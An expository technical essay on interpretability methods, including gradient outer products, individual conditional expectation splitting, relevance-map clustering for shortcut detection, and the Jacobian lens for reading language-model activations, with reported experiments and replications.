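Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that neural networks compute something like M as they learn. If W is the weight matrix of a layer, WᵀW describes how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input. They hypothesized that training makes WᵀW proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's input. They proved this for some special training procedures and tested it on ordinary ones. In networks trained on 121 tabular tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85.

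They also used the matrix to find a shortcut in a network that detected lipstick in photographs of faces. The network was 90.79% accurate, but the diagonal of M was largest at the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. This is a good test because it changes the images instead of relying on more gradients.

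The same paper introduced the *Recursive Feature Machine*. It fits a kernel machine, which predicts from the similarity between inputs, and computes M for the fitted model. It then uses M to redefine similarity so that influential directions count for more, and repeats. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, explain why this can work with little data. They study polynomials that depend on only a few directions out of d. A kernel machine needs on the order of d⁴ examples to predict a polynomial of degree 4 accurately. But if the part of the polynomial up to degree 2 involves all the relevant directions, the top eigenvectors of M can recover them from slightly more than d² examples. When d is 100, ignoring constants, that is a little over ten thousand examples instead of a hundred million. The proof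 assumes that input coordinates are independently +1 or −1 and that the relevant directions spread over many coordinates, which real activations don't satisfy.

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) applied Recursive Feature Machines to language models. At each layer, they trained one to predict from the activations whether a text contains a concept, such as a hallucinated answer. They took the top eigenvectors of its M as concept directions, measured the activations along them, and combined the measurements from all layers in a final classifier. Several eigenvectors together can capture a concept that no single direction captures. On the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, the gain over linear methods was small. With Llama-3.1-8B, combining all layers gave 93.8% accuracy with Recursive Feature Machines and 93.5% with logistic regression. When each method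 used only its best layer, logistic regression was more accurate, at 92.8% compared with 91.6%.

### What the matrix leaves out

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, because if v is an eigenvector of M, so is −v, with the same eigenvalue. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) add the leading eigenvector to a model's activations to activate a concept and subtract it to suppress the concept, so the wrong sign would reverse both effects. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses the sign that makes activations along the vector correlate positively with the concept's labels. This gives one sign for the whole dataset, so if the direction has opposite effects in two domains, the sign will be wrong for one of them.

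For a function with many outputs, researchers replace ∇f ∇fᵀ with JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian, and this loses more information than just the sign. Any rotation of the outputs leaves JᵀJ unchanged, so the matrix measures how far the outputs move but not which of them move. For a language model, M could therefore identify an influential direction without indicating which words it promotes.

M also doesn't show where a direction matters. In *xRFM*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use a function that depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. A single Recursive Feature Machine identifies all seven variables as relevant but doesn't separate the two cases. Their method, xRFM, splits the data at the median along the leading eigenvector, repeats this within each part, and fits a separate model to each final subset. In this example, it splits on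 x₀ first and then finds the right three variables on each side.

Splitting alone is not enough when the domains differ only in sign. The table compares the product with another function on the same 50/50 data.

| | x₁·x₂ | (x₁² + x₂²)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (x₂, x₁) | (x₁, x₂) |
| Mean gradient, all data | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| M, all data | identity | identity |
| M within A, and within B | identity | identity |
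| Mean gradient within A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Mean gradient within B | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

In the product, the effect of x₁ reverses between domains, while in the other function it depends on x₁ itself, in the same way in both domains. M is the identity for both functions, in the pooled data and within each domain, so only the signed means within domains distinguish them. Signed averages are therefore still useful as long as the effect has the same sign at all the inputs being averaged.

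Sometimes the relevant direction changes gradually and there are no distinct groups to split. Suppose a function of two variables depends only on the angle around a circle and is equally steep everywhere on it. At each point only the direction along the circle matters, but over the whole circle M is a multiple of the identity, as if every direction mattered equally. *Local EGOP for Continuous Index Learning* (Kokot, Hemmady and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by averaging outer products only around the point of interest. The method gives nearby data more weight and uses the resulting matrix to decide what counts as nearby in the next round. This recovers the local direction, but it produces a separate matrix for every point instead of a global readout.

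Finally, squaring makes M sensitive to extreme slopes. If 999 of 1,000 inputs have slope 1 and the other has slope 100, the mean absolute slope is about 1.1, but the mean squared slope is about 11, and about nine tenths of that comes from the one extreme input. Campolongo and colleagues also considered squared effects but preferred absolute values because they are more robust.

### A lens shared by many images

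Distance needs no sign, so the average gradient outer product is well suited to measuring it. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, use one to estimate how different two images look to a person. Comparing pixels works badly because people barely notice some large changes and easily notice some small ones. Their *Jacobian Lens Distance* starts from DINOv2-S, an image network trained without human judgements of quality. The network divides an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and represents each patch by a vector of 384 numbers. Saini and colleagues take these vectors after the first of the network's 12 blocks, where they still record local detail. J is the Jacobian of the network's final output with respect to one of these patch vectors, and JᵀJ is averaged over patches and images. They note that squaring before averaging stops responses of opposite sign from cancelling.

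The fit uses 100 unlabelled images and takes about 35 seconds on one graphics processor. To avoid computing every row of J, the researchers multiply the outputs by random weights v and differentiate the sum, which gives Jᵀv for all patches at once. The outer product of Jᵀv with itself equals JᵀJ on average. They keep the top 64 eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues make up 76.5% of the total, and use them as the lens for every image. To compare two images, they measure how far each patch vector moves along those 64 directions and take the root mean square over patches. For the full distance, they also blur fine colour detail beforehand and add a term for the change in the network's final output.

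They tested the distance by its rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over four databases of distorted images.

| Directions of the patch vector used | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All 384 | 0.772 |
| 64 random ones | 0.772 |
| 64 with the most variance | 0.851 |
| 64 from the lens | 0.905 |
| 64 from the lens, with colour blur and output term | 0.926 |

The best competing method, VSI, scored 0.915. Choosing directions by their effect on the output clearly helps, since random directions add nothing and high-variance directions add less. But the table has no row for directions from a signed average of the Jacobians, so it doesn't show how much the squaring contributed. Human ratings helped choose the block and the number of directions, but weren't used to fit the lens. On images produced by restoration software, the full distance scored 0.624, well below the 0.759 of DreamSim,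 a method trained on human judgements.

Saini and colleagues also checked whether one lens is adequate for every image. They fitted a separate lens to each of 125 images, twice with different random samples. They then measured the overlap between lenses on a scale where identical sets of directions score 1 and random ones score 0.167. The median overlap between a single-image lens and the shared lens was 0.72. Two lenses fitted to the same image overlapped by only 0.69, so most of the apparent difference between images is noise from the fitting. The researchers also used one of each image's two fits to evaluate the other fit and the shared lens. The shared lens captured more of the network's sensitivity than the image's own lens for 103 of the 125 images. Its median loss compared with the best lens for each image was 5.0%.

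This is good evidence that a shared lens works for these images, but noise limits what the test can detect. An image's own lens could do worse than the shared one just because it comes from less data, even if the images differ somewhat. The 100 fitting images and the 25 others also come from standard collections of mostly ordinary photographs. Saini and colleagues suggest refitting on about 100 representative images for a new domain. Finally, the overlap compares only the directions the network is sensitive to, so two images with exactly opposite Jacobians would have the same JᵀJ, and their lenses would overlap perfectly.

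## Groups hidden by global summaries of image and tabular models

A mean slope reduces a feature's effect to one number. People who work with tabular data often prefer a curve, which can show, for example, that predicted risk falls with age up to 40 and rises afterwards. But the usual curve is still an average over cases, so opposite effects can cancel at every point along it.

### One curve per case

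To draw a *partial dependence plot* for age, set everyone's age to 20, leave their other features as they are, and average the model's predictions. Then do the same for 21, 22 and so on. With n cases,

partial dependence at x = (1/n) × the sum over cases i of f(x, other features of case i)

The slope of this plot at age 30 is the average slope in age when everyone's age is set to 30.

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues suggested drawing the n curves separately. Each of these *individual conditional expectation* curves shows how the prediction for one case changes with the feature, and their mean is the partial dependence plot. The curves are parallel if the feature doesn't interact with others, meaning that no other feature alters its effect.

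They simulated 1,000 cases from

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂·[x₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket equals 1 when x₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each feature is uniform between −1 and 1. The slope in x₂ is +5 for about half the cases and −5 for the rest. They fitted a set of boosted decision trees to the data. The partial dependence plot for x₂ was nearly flat, as if x₂ didn't matter, while the individual curves formed two bundles, one rising steeply and one falling steeply.

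The same example contains an effect that slopes don't show. Changing x₃ does nothing until it crosses zero, where the output jumps by 10x₂, up in some cases and down in others. The average curve for x₃ is flat too, but taking absolute values or outer products of gradients wouldn't help, because the true function has a slope of zero in x₃ at almost every input. An individual curve shows the jump because it covers the feature's whole range.

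Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trial of 156 patients with depression who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average curve for treatment was flat, but switching treatment changed individual patients' predicted symptom scores by anything from −3 to +3 points, a range that matters clinically. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

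A flexible model with 37 background variables and 156 patients could easily produce such differences by chance. To check, the researchers fitted a model in which treatment has the same effect on everyone and used it to generate 19 artificial datasets. They refitted the flexible model to each one and placed the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. If the effect were uniform, a viewer would pick out the real plot only one time in 20. They judged it clearly identifiable. The same test gave weaker support in a study of white wines, where a neural network's predicted rating rose with pH for strong wines and fell for many weaker ones. The real wine plot was easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones.

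Partial dependence also requires predictions for combinations that may never occur, such as a two-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms. *Accumulated local effects* avoid most such combinations by averaging the slope at each value of a feature only over cases near that value, then adding up these averages from the lowest value to the highest. Opposite slopes among those nearby cases still cancel in the average.

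### Splitting the data where the curves differ

*VINE* (2019) points out that individual curves become hard to read when there are thousands of them. The curves also don't show which feature makes them differ. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) solves both problems by splitting the data with a decision tree.

1. Subtract each curve's own mean from it, so that only its shape counts.
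2. Measure how much the curves in a group disagree. At each of several points along the feature, add up the squared distances between the curves and the group's mean curve, then sum over the points. Call the total R.
3. For every other feature and every possible threshold, split the group in two and compute R(left) + R(right).
4. Keep the split with the lowest sum, and repeat within each part until the improvement is too small.

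The researchers prove that R depends only on interactions with the feature of interest. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, splitting at x₃ = 0 would reduce R to zero for the true function, because all the curves on each side have the same slope.

Their own simulated example is a little harder, since the slope in x₂ depends on two other features.

| Slope in x₂ | x₁ ≤ 0 | x₁ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
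| x₃ = 0 | 8 | 16 |
| x₃ = 1 | −8 | 0 |

The four groups are equally common, so the average slope is 4, which is wrong for every group. The researchers fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to 500 cases. REPID split first on x₃, which removed 83.5% of R, and then on x₁ in both halves, which removed another 14%. The correct shares, calculated from the slopes in the table, are 80% and 20%, so the method found the right groups and roughly the right importance for each split.

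In real data on Titanic passengers, the average curve shows predicted survival falling with age until about 20 and then levelling off. REPID's splits, mainly on sex, ticket class and fare, removed only 64% of the disagreement. Even so, they separated men in the middle and lower classes, whose predicted survival dropped sharply between infancy and their twenties, from women in higher classes or with expensive tickets, whose predicted survival was high at every age.

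REPID builds a separate tree for each feature of interest, which gets confusing when there are several. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to GADGET, which chooses splits that reduce the sum of R over several features at once. GADGET also works with accumulated local effects and with plots of SHAP values. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, a single split into working days and other days removed 88% of the disagreement. The global curve for the hour of the day had hidden that rentals peak at rush hour and dip around midday on working days, with the reverse pattern on other days.

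Differences between groups can raise questions of fairness. COMPAS is commercial software that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to reproduce its ratings for 3,373 defendants. On average, the model predicted slightly higher risk for African-American defendants than for Caucasian ones. GADGET split the defendants into four groups by age and number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the disagreement. The differences by ethnicity and gender were largest for people over 32 with many prior crimes and for younger people with few. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to how much ethnicity affects the model's prediction for a given defendant. These results describe the researchers' model, which may differ from COMPAS.

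Sometimes the relevant groups are obvious beforehand. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek, 2023) averages SHAP values and prediction curves over the shots of one team or player, because an average over everybody's shots helps little in judging that team or player.

### Clustering relevance maps

Averaging is harder to justify for images, because the same pixel can show a sail in one photograph and sky in another. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the example of a network that recognises ships. The best evidence is the wheelhouse in some pictures and the sails or the bow in others. The average map over all ships highlights the centre of the image, which shows only that photographers tend to put ships there.

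Their alternative, *spectral relevance analysis*, groups the maps before anyone interprets them.

It starts with a *relevance map* for each image, computed by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through the model from the class score, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it in proportion to their contributions. The resulting pixel scores add up to the class score, so the map is an attribution rather than a gradient.

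They shrink every map to 20 × 20 values and build a *similarity graph*, in which each map is linked to the few maps most like it. To test whether the graph falls into separate pieces, they use the matrix L = D − W, where W has a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and D is the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. L sends a vector to zero exactly when the vector is constant on each connected piece, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces. Real clusters usually have a few links between them, which makes some eigenvalues that would otherwise be zero small but nonzero. A jump from these to larger values, called an *eigengap*, suggests how many clusters there are. A person then looks at examples from each cluster and works out what they have in common.

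The best-known result, which concerns horses, comes from a comparison of two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a summary of small image patches to a linear model. The neural network was clearly better over all 20 classes, with a mean average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others) of 72.12% against 59.99%. The two were almost equal on horses, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

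The clusters explained why the older classifier did so well. Its relevance maps for horses fell into four groups:

- a horse and rider;
- hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions;
- a copyright tag in upright photographs;
- a copyright tag in wide photographs.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag at the bottom or bottom left, because they came from the same online collection. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Erasing the tag had practically no effect on the neural network's output.

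Accuracy couldn't reveal this problem, since the tag was about as common in the test images as in the training images and worked equally well in both. The average relevance map offered a clue, as it was bright along the bottom and in the bottom left corner. But the average map for boats was also bright along the bottom, because the classifier relied on water, so you can't tell from a bright area what caused it. An average also can't distinguish a classifier that relies slightly on the corner in every image from one that relies on it completely in a fifth of them, since the mean relevance is 0.2 whether the corner has 0.2 in every image or 1 in a fifth of them and 0 in the rest.

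The neural network also had a shortcut, which the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps by eye. Large eigengaps for the class "aeroplane" led them to a cluster with relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network needed square inputs, and the software made photographs square by copying their border pixels outwards. For aeroplanes this usually produced strips of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for an aeroplane. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other kind of padding.

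Other researchers have since adapted the method. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) draws its two-dimensional overview from the coordinates that the clustering produces, so the visible groups match the computed clusters more closely. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies the analysis to brain scans and computes a mean relevance map for each cluster. Averaging is safer after clustering, provided that the maps within each cluster are alike.

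### One explanation for each cluster

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to tabular data, using a method called global attribution mapping. The method takes the absolute values of each case's attributions and rescales them to add up to 1. It then compares cases by how they rank the features, counting disagreements about heavily weighted features more. K-medoids clustering sorts the cases into K groups and picks the most central case in each. The output is a short list of these central cases' explanations, each with the number of cases it represents. Each explanation therefore belongs to a real case, whereas a mean explanation might not match any case.

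To test the method, they made a dataset in which only feature A predicted the label in half the cases and only feature B did in the other half. They trained a small neural network on it, explained 2,000 test cases with LIME, and clustered the explanations.

| Group | Weight on A | Weight on B | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 953 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1,047 |

If every case resembled its group's representative, the overall average would be about 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B, and both features would seem moderately important for every case. When the researchers made A the useful feature in 75% of cases, the method put 72% of them in A's group.

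Global attribution mapping discards signs, so it can't find groups that differ only in the direction of an effect. For the product x₁·x₂ with equal shares of domains A and B, both features have the SHAP value x₁·x₂/2. Taking absolute values and rescaling gives every input the attribution (½, ½), so no choice of K could separate the two domains.

### Clusters that come from the method

K-medoids returns K groups from any dataset, including one with no groups in it. Even when the groups are real, the result may depend on how someone computed the attributions or measured the distance between them.

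One of the two versions of the distance used in global attribution mapping can treat two cases that barely disagree as further apart than two that disagree almost completely. For each pair of features that two cases rank in opposite order, it adds the product of both features' weights in both cases. For the two representatives in the table, this is 0.93 × 0.07 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.003. Two cases with nearly equal weights, (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), are about 0.06 apart, 20 times as far. This did no harm in the test because, with only two features, cases that rank them in the same order are at distance zero. With many features, it could distort the groups.

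Ibrahim and colleagues compared three attribution methods on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. The methods were LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input. They clustered each method's attributions for 1,000 mushrooms into three groups. Odour and spore colour were prominent with both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but the two methods produced different groups, and changing the baseline altered some of the weights and ranks. Nobody knows the correct groups for this network, so the comparison can't show which method is right.

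REPID and GADGET can avoid part of this problem by using individual curves, which record the model's predictions as an input is changed and so need no attribution method. With SHAP values, the choice of attribution method matters again. Herbinger and colleagues ran GADGET on simulated data whose correct solution needed several levels of splits. It went beyond the first split in about 90% of 30 runs when they used partial dependence, accumulated local effects, or SHAP values recomputed after each split. When they computed the SHAP values only once, it went beyond the first split in 10% of runs.

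Trees can also split on the wrong feature. In another simulation, x₂ altered the effect of x₁, while x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂ that did not alter any feature's effect. GADGET sometimes split on x₃ anyway. To prevent this, the researchers added a test that shuffles the outcomes and refits the model many times to measure how much the curves disagree by chance. The tree can then split only on features whose curves disagree more than that. The test correctly excluded x₃. In 1,000 simulations without interactions, it falsely flagged each feature about 5% of the time, as intended.

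VINE clusters the curves first and then looks for a rule, which is more fragile. When Herbinger and colleagues tried it on their own simulated example with two clusters, it separated the curves sensibly by x₃. When it started with five clusters and merged them into three, some groups mixed curves of different shapes.

Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with maps of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 values, and with a graph that used actual distances instead of simple links. They also clustered the photographs themselves, which produced groups based on colour and composition. The neural network's maps formed a single connected cluster. The tag clusters appeared only in the maps of the classifier that used the tag, so neither the photographs alone nor the clustering procedure can explain them.

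These checks all used the same attribution method, and a different one might have shown less. In the researchers' study of a network that plays the video game Breakout, relevance maps showed its growing reliance on a tunnel through the wall of bricks, while gradient maps gave the tunnel no weight. The strongest evidence that the tag mattered is therefore the experiment on the images, because erasing the tag or pasting it onto a car changes the classifier's output whichever attribution method is used.

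## How the Jacobian lens builds one readout from many Jacobians

Tabular models have named features, such as age or pH, but halfway through a language model there is only a residual-stream vector of several thousand numbers at each token position, and a person can't interpret the individual numbers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a signed average of Jacobians to turn such a vector into a ranked list of words. How well it works is therefore a good test of how much such an average can do.

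### The logit lens

A language model rescales its last residual-stream vector to a standard size before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, and the softmax function then turns the token scores into probabilities. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies these last steps to a vector h from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist:

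logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

This works near the end of the model because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a late vector already resembles the final one. Earlier vectors resemble it less, because only the last few layers have to match the unembedding, and a middle layer can store a concept along any direction that later layers can use.

The *tuned lens* tries to correct for this by training a linear map plus a constant for each layer, so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Like a regression, it uses any correlation between the vector and the prediction, whether or not the vector causes the prediction.

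### From a thousand texts to one matrix

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) uses derivatives instead. Its algorithm produces one matrix J for each layer ℓ. In the steps below, d is the length of the residual-stream vectors.

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens. Store the vector h at layer ℓ and the final vector z at every position.
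2. Choose one of the d coordinates of z and add up its values over all positions. Backpropagate from this sum, which means working backwards through the network to find the slope of the sum with respect to every stored h.
3. Average these slopes over the positions. The result is one row of the matrix for this text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other coordinates to fill in all d rows. Each backward pass goes through every layer, so the same passes provide the matrices for all layers.
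5. Do this for 1,000 texts that resemble the model's training data, and average the 1,000 matrices.

A token can affect its own position and later ones but never earlier ones. The slope at position t therefore adds up the effects of h at t on the final vectors at all positions t′ from t onwards:

J = average over texts and positions t of [ Σ ∂z(t′)/∂h(t), summed over t′ ≥ t ]

To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J, and then normalises and unembeds the result as the model would:

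J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

Sorting the tokens by score gives the readout. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the method is the same as the logit lens. Fitting J requires d backward passes per text, but a researcher does it only once per model, and each reading afterwards takes one extra matrix multiplication.

A Jacobian describes the response to a small change, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation. The readout therefore lists the words that the activation would promote if the network responded to all of it as it responds, on average, to a small change, which is different from forecasting the next word.

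### How positions enter the average

The formula in the paper averages over both t and t′, but the code sums over the later positions t′ and averages only over the source positions t, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each text, where activations have unusual statistics.

If all texts are equally long and the average in the formula weights every pair of positions equally, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. But the formula could also mean averaging over each source position's later positions first, which gives a different matrix. For example, in a text with 128 positions and no skipping, direction A might raise a word's score by 1 at the current position and have no later effect, while direction B might raise it by 0.05 at the current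 position and every later one.

| | Direction A | Direction B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over later positions, as in the code | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 times |
| Average over later positions | 0.042 | 0.05 | 1.2 times |

The code therefore favours directions with lasting effects. It also gives more influence to tokens near the start of a text. After the code skips 16 positions, the first source position contributes its effects on 112 positions and the last contributes its effect on one.

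The sum keeps the sign of each effect, so if an activation makes a word less likely now and more likely ten tokens later, the two effects partly cancel before any averaging over texts. Yan and colleagues found that the effects are concentrated in a few pairs of positions, mostly close together. Modifying the lens based on this finding improved its readouts of intermediate concepts, which suggests that weighting all pairs equally is convenient but not ideal.

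### The reason for averaging over texts

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many texts to separate the model's general tendency to say a word from its use of that word's concept in one text. Suppose the model reads "The capital of France is". A push towards the concept of France raises the score of "Paris", because the model is using France to look up a capital. The same push might raise "euro" in a text about currencies and "French" in a text about languages. If the concept also makes the model somewhat more likely to say "France" in all these texts, the average keeps this effect and weakens the others.

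Averaging dilutes the particular uses only if they vary enough. When they are unrelated from text to text, averaging N texts shrinks them by a factor of about √N. Adding more text of the same kind won't remove a use that is common in the corpus. Which directions survive is partly a mathematical question, and Ostrow and colleagues have tested a theory of it on open models.

### Reading and swapping unspoken concepts

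The main evidence for the lens comes from prompts in which the model has to work out something it does not output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, 21 appears first in the J-lens readout, then 42 at a somewhat later layer, and 49 only in the last layers, which is the order in which the calculation produces them.

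A word could appear in the readout without playing any part in the model's reasoning, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations. Each token has a *J-lens vector*, the token's direction in the residual stream (its row of W_U·J). To swap "spider" for "ant", they found how much of each vector the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. When they did this at every position, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

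They repeated this with 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matches the new concept became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap is unlikely to work only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the answer "8". If that were the reason, swapping the answers directly should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 percent.

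Another experiment bears more directly on averaging because it uses the same vectors for several purposes. The researchers swapped the vector for France with the vector for China in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. They also swapped months, animals and number words, covering 16 kinds of question. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. So one fixed direction can work in many contexts, but even the stronger swap failed in about half the trials. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers by some other route, or its direction for a number may differ from the J-lens vector. Averaging over many different uses of a number could cause such a mismatch, though this experiment can't show whether it did.

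The J-lens directions also seem to affect the model's answers more than their share of the variance suggests. For 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues estimated the direction of the intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They split this direction into a combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder.

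### Comparison with the other lenses

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The sets included factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words and prompts in other languages. A lens succeeded if the concept was among its top k words at any layer. The researchers combined each lens's success rates for different values of k into one score.

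The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and larger for the other four. The tuned lens came last. It tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the final answer from early layers onwards, as one might expect since it is trained to match the final output. On the two-step prompts, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

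The score rises when a lens lists the right concept but doesn't fall when it also lists irrelevant ones, so it gives little information about false alarms. Someone who already knows what to look for will find the lens more reliable than someone who has to guess which of its top words matter.

The order reverses for predicting the next token, where the tuned lens is best and the J-lens is worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see intermediate steps, not the output. We would also expect this result because an average derivative, unlike a regression, isn't fitted to predict the output.

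### What the robustness tests varied

The appendix tests most of the choices in the algorithm on Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers fitted lenses on between 1 and 1,000 texts. The J-lens beat the other two lenses with as few as 10 texts, and adding more improved it only modestly, so sampling noise is a minor problem for this model. But even a lens fitted on one text averages over about a hundred positions, so the test never included a lens built from a single Jacobian. Fast convergence also doesn't show that the average suits every context. In the earlier product example with a 90/10 mix of domains, the mean slope converges quickly to 0.8, but no input has that slope.

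One variant kept only the effect on the current position, and another kept only the effects on later positions. The researchers describe the results as fairly consistent across variants, but the current-position variant does only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the J-lens's advantage in these tests comes from including effects on later positions.

In a transformer, *attention* determines which earlier positions each position draws information from. A small change to an activation can alter both that information and the attention pattern. Freezing the pattern during backpropagation removes the second effect, and this sometimes gave directions with a larger causal effect on the output.

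For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used the second-to-last layer as the target instead of the final layer, which slightly improved the readouts. Using the median instead of the mean across texts made little difference. The target can matter much more in other designs. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) fitted lenses to models that run the same layers repeatedly. The readout failed with the final state as the target but worked with a different target and the same texts and averaging, so the choice of target caused the failure.

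The appendix reports that restricting the distribution of texts brought no meaningful improvement, but it doesn't name the kinds of text or give scores. The two examples it describes restrict positions within a text, one by leaving out the first several tokens and the other by leaving out positions where the next token is not a letter or number. The published tests therefore don't show whether a lens fitted to program code, for example, would give a different readout for the same activation. Individual readouts could change even if the total score stayed the same.

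The limitations section mentions averaging as one possible source of error. At some positions, the top words make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether the cause is noise from averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they fail to recognise. The restriction to single tokens is certainly a problem, since "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black", though a variant called the template lens can name longer words. The J-lens shows almost nothing intelligible in roughly the first third of the network. Either those layers contain no concepts the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian cannot detect them.

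### Replications on open models

Anthropic invited a public review of its paper and gave the reviewer an advance draft. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* separates the claim that models store intermediate results in a common "cognitive space" from the claim that the J-lens is a better way to find it than the logit lens. The reviewer finds the first claim by far the more interesting. The reviewer's team reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, averaging the Jacobians over only 25 texts. They also found that, on ambiguous sentences, the lens showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean", and suppressing the directions for these tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. The reviewer expects the average Jacobian to be a noisy approximation, and recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

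*JLence* tried to reproduce six results on four smaller models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and succeeded with five. One prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. In Gemma-2-9b, which has 42 layers, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens did not rank "Paris" first until layer 31. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency together.

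Selectivity did not hold in the smaller models. In Anthropic's experiments, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's answer about which language a passage was in, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish. In the smaller models, the same kind of swap also changed the continuation to French. The France-to-China swap was not always selective either. When *JLence* applied it to a prompt about Germany, Gemma-2-9b replaced "Berlin" with "Beijing", although Qwen2.5-7B did not.

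*JLence* attributes the failed selectivity to model size, which is plausible because a small model may use the same directions for many purposes. Averaging could also be the cause, since a swap will affect Germany as well if the vector for France contains effects that many European countries share. The reproduction also used small corpora for some of its fits and chose directions by a simpler method than Anthropic's. Its results can't show which of these explanations is right.

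Model size better explains another difference. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top word matched the model's own prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched at least as often as the J-lens. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens matched 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. The paper used the same method on both models, which belong to the same family.

### The failure on GPT-2

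The most negative result comes from GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. An independent replication used 60 prompts to check how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43.

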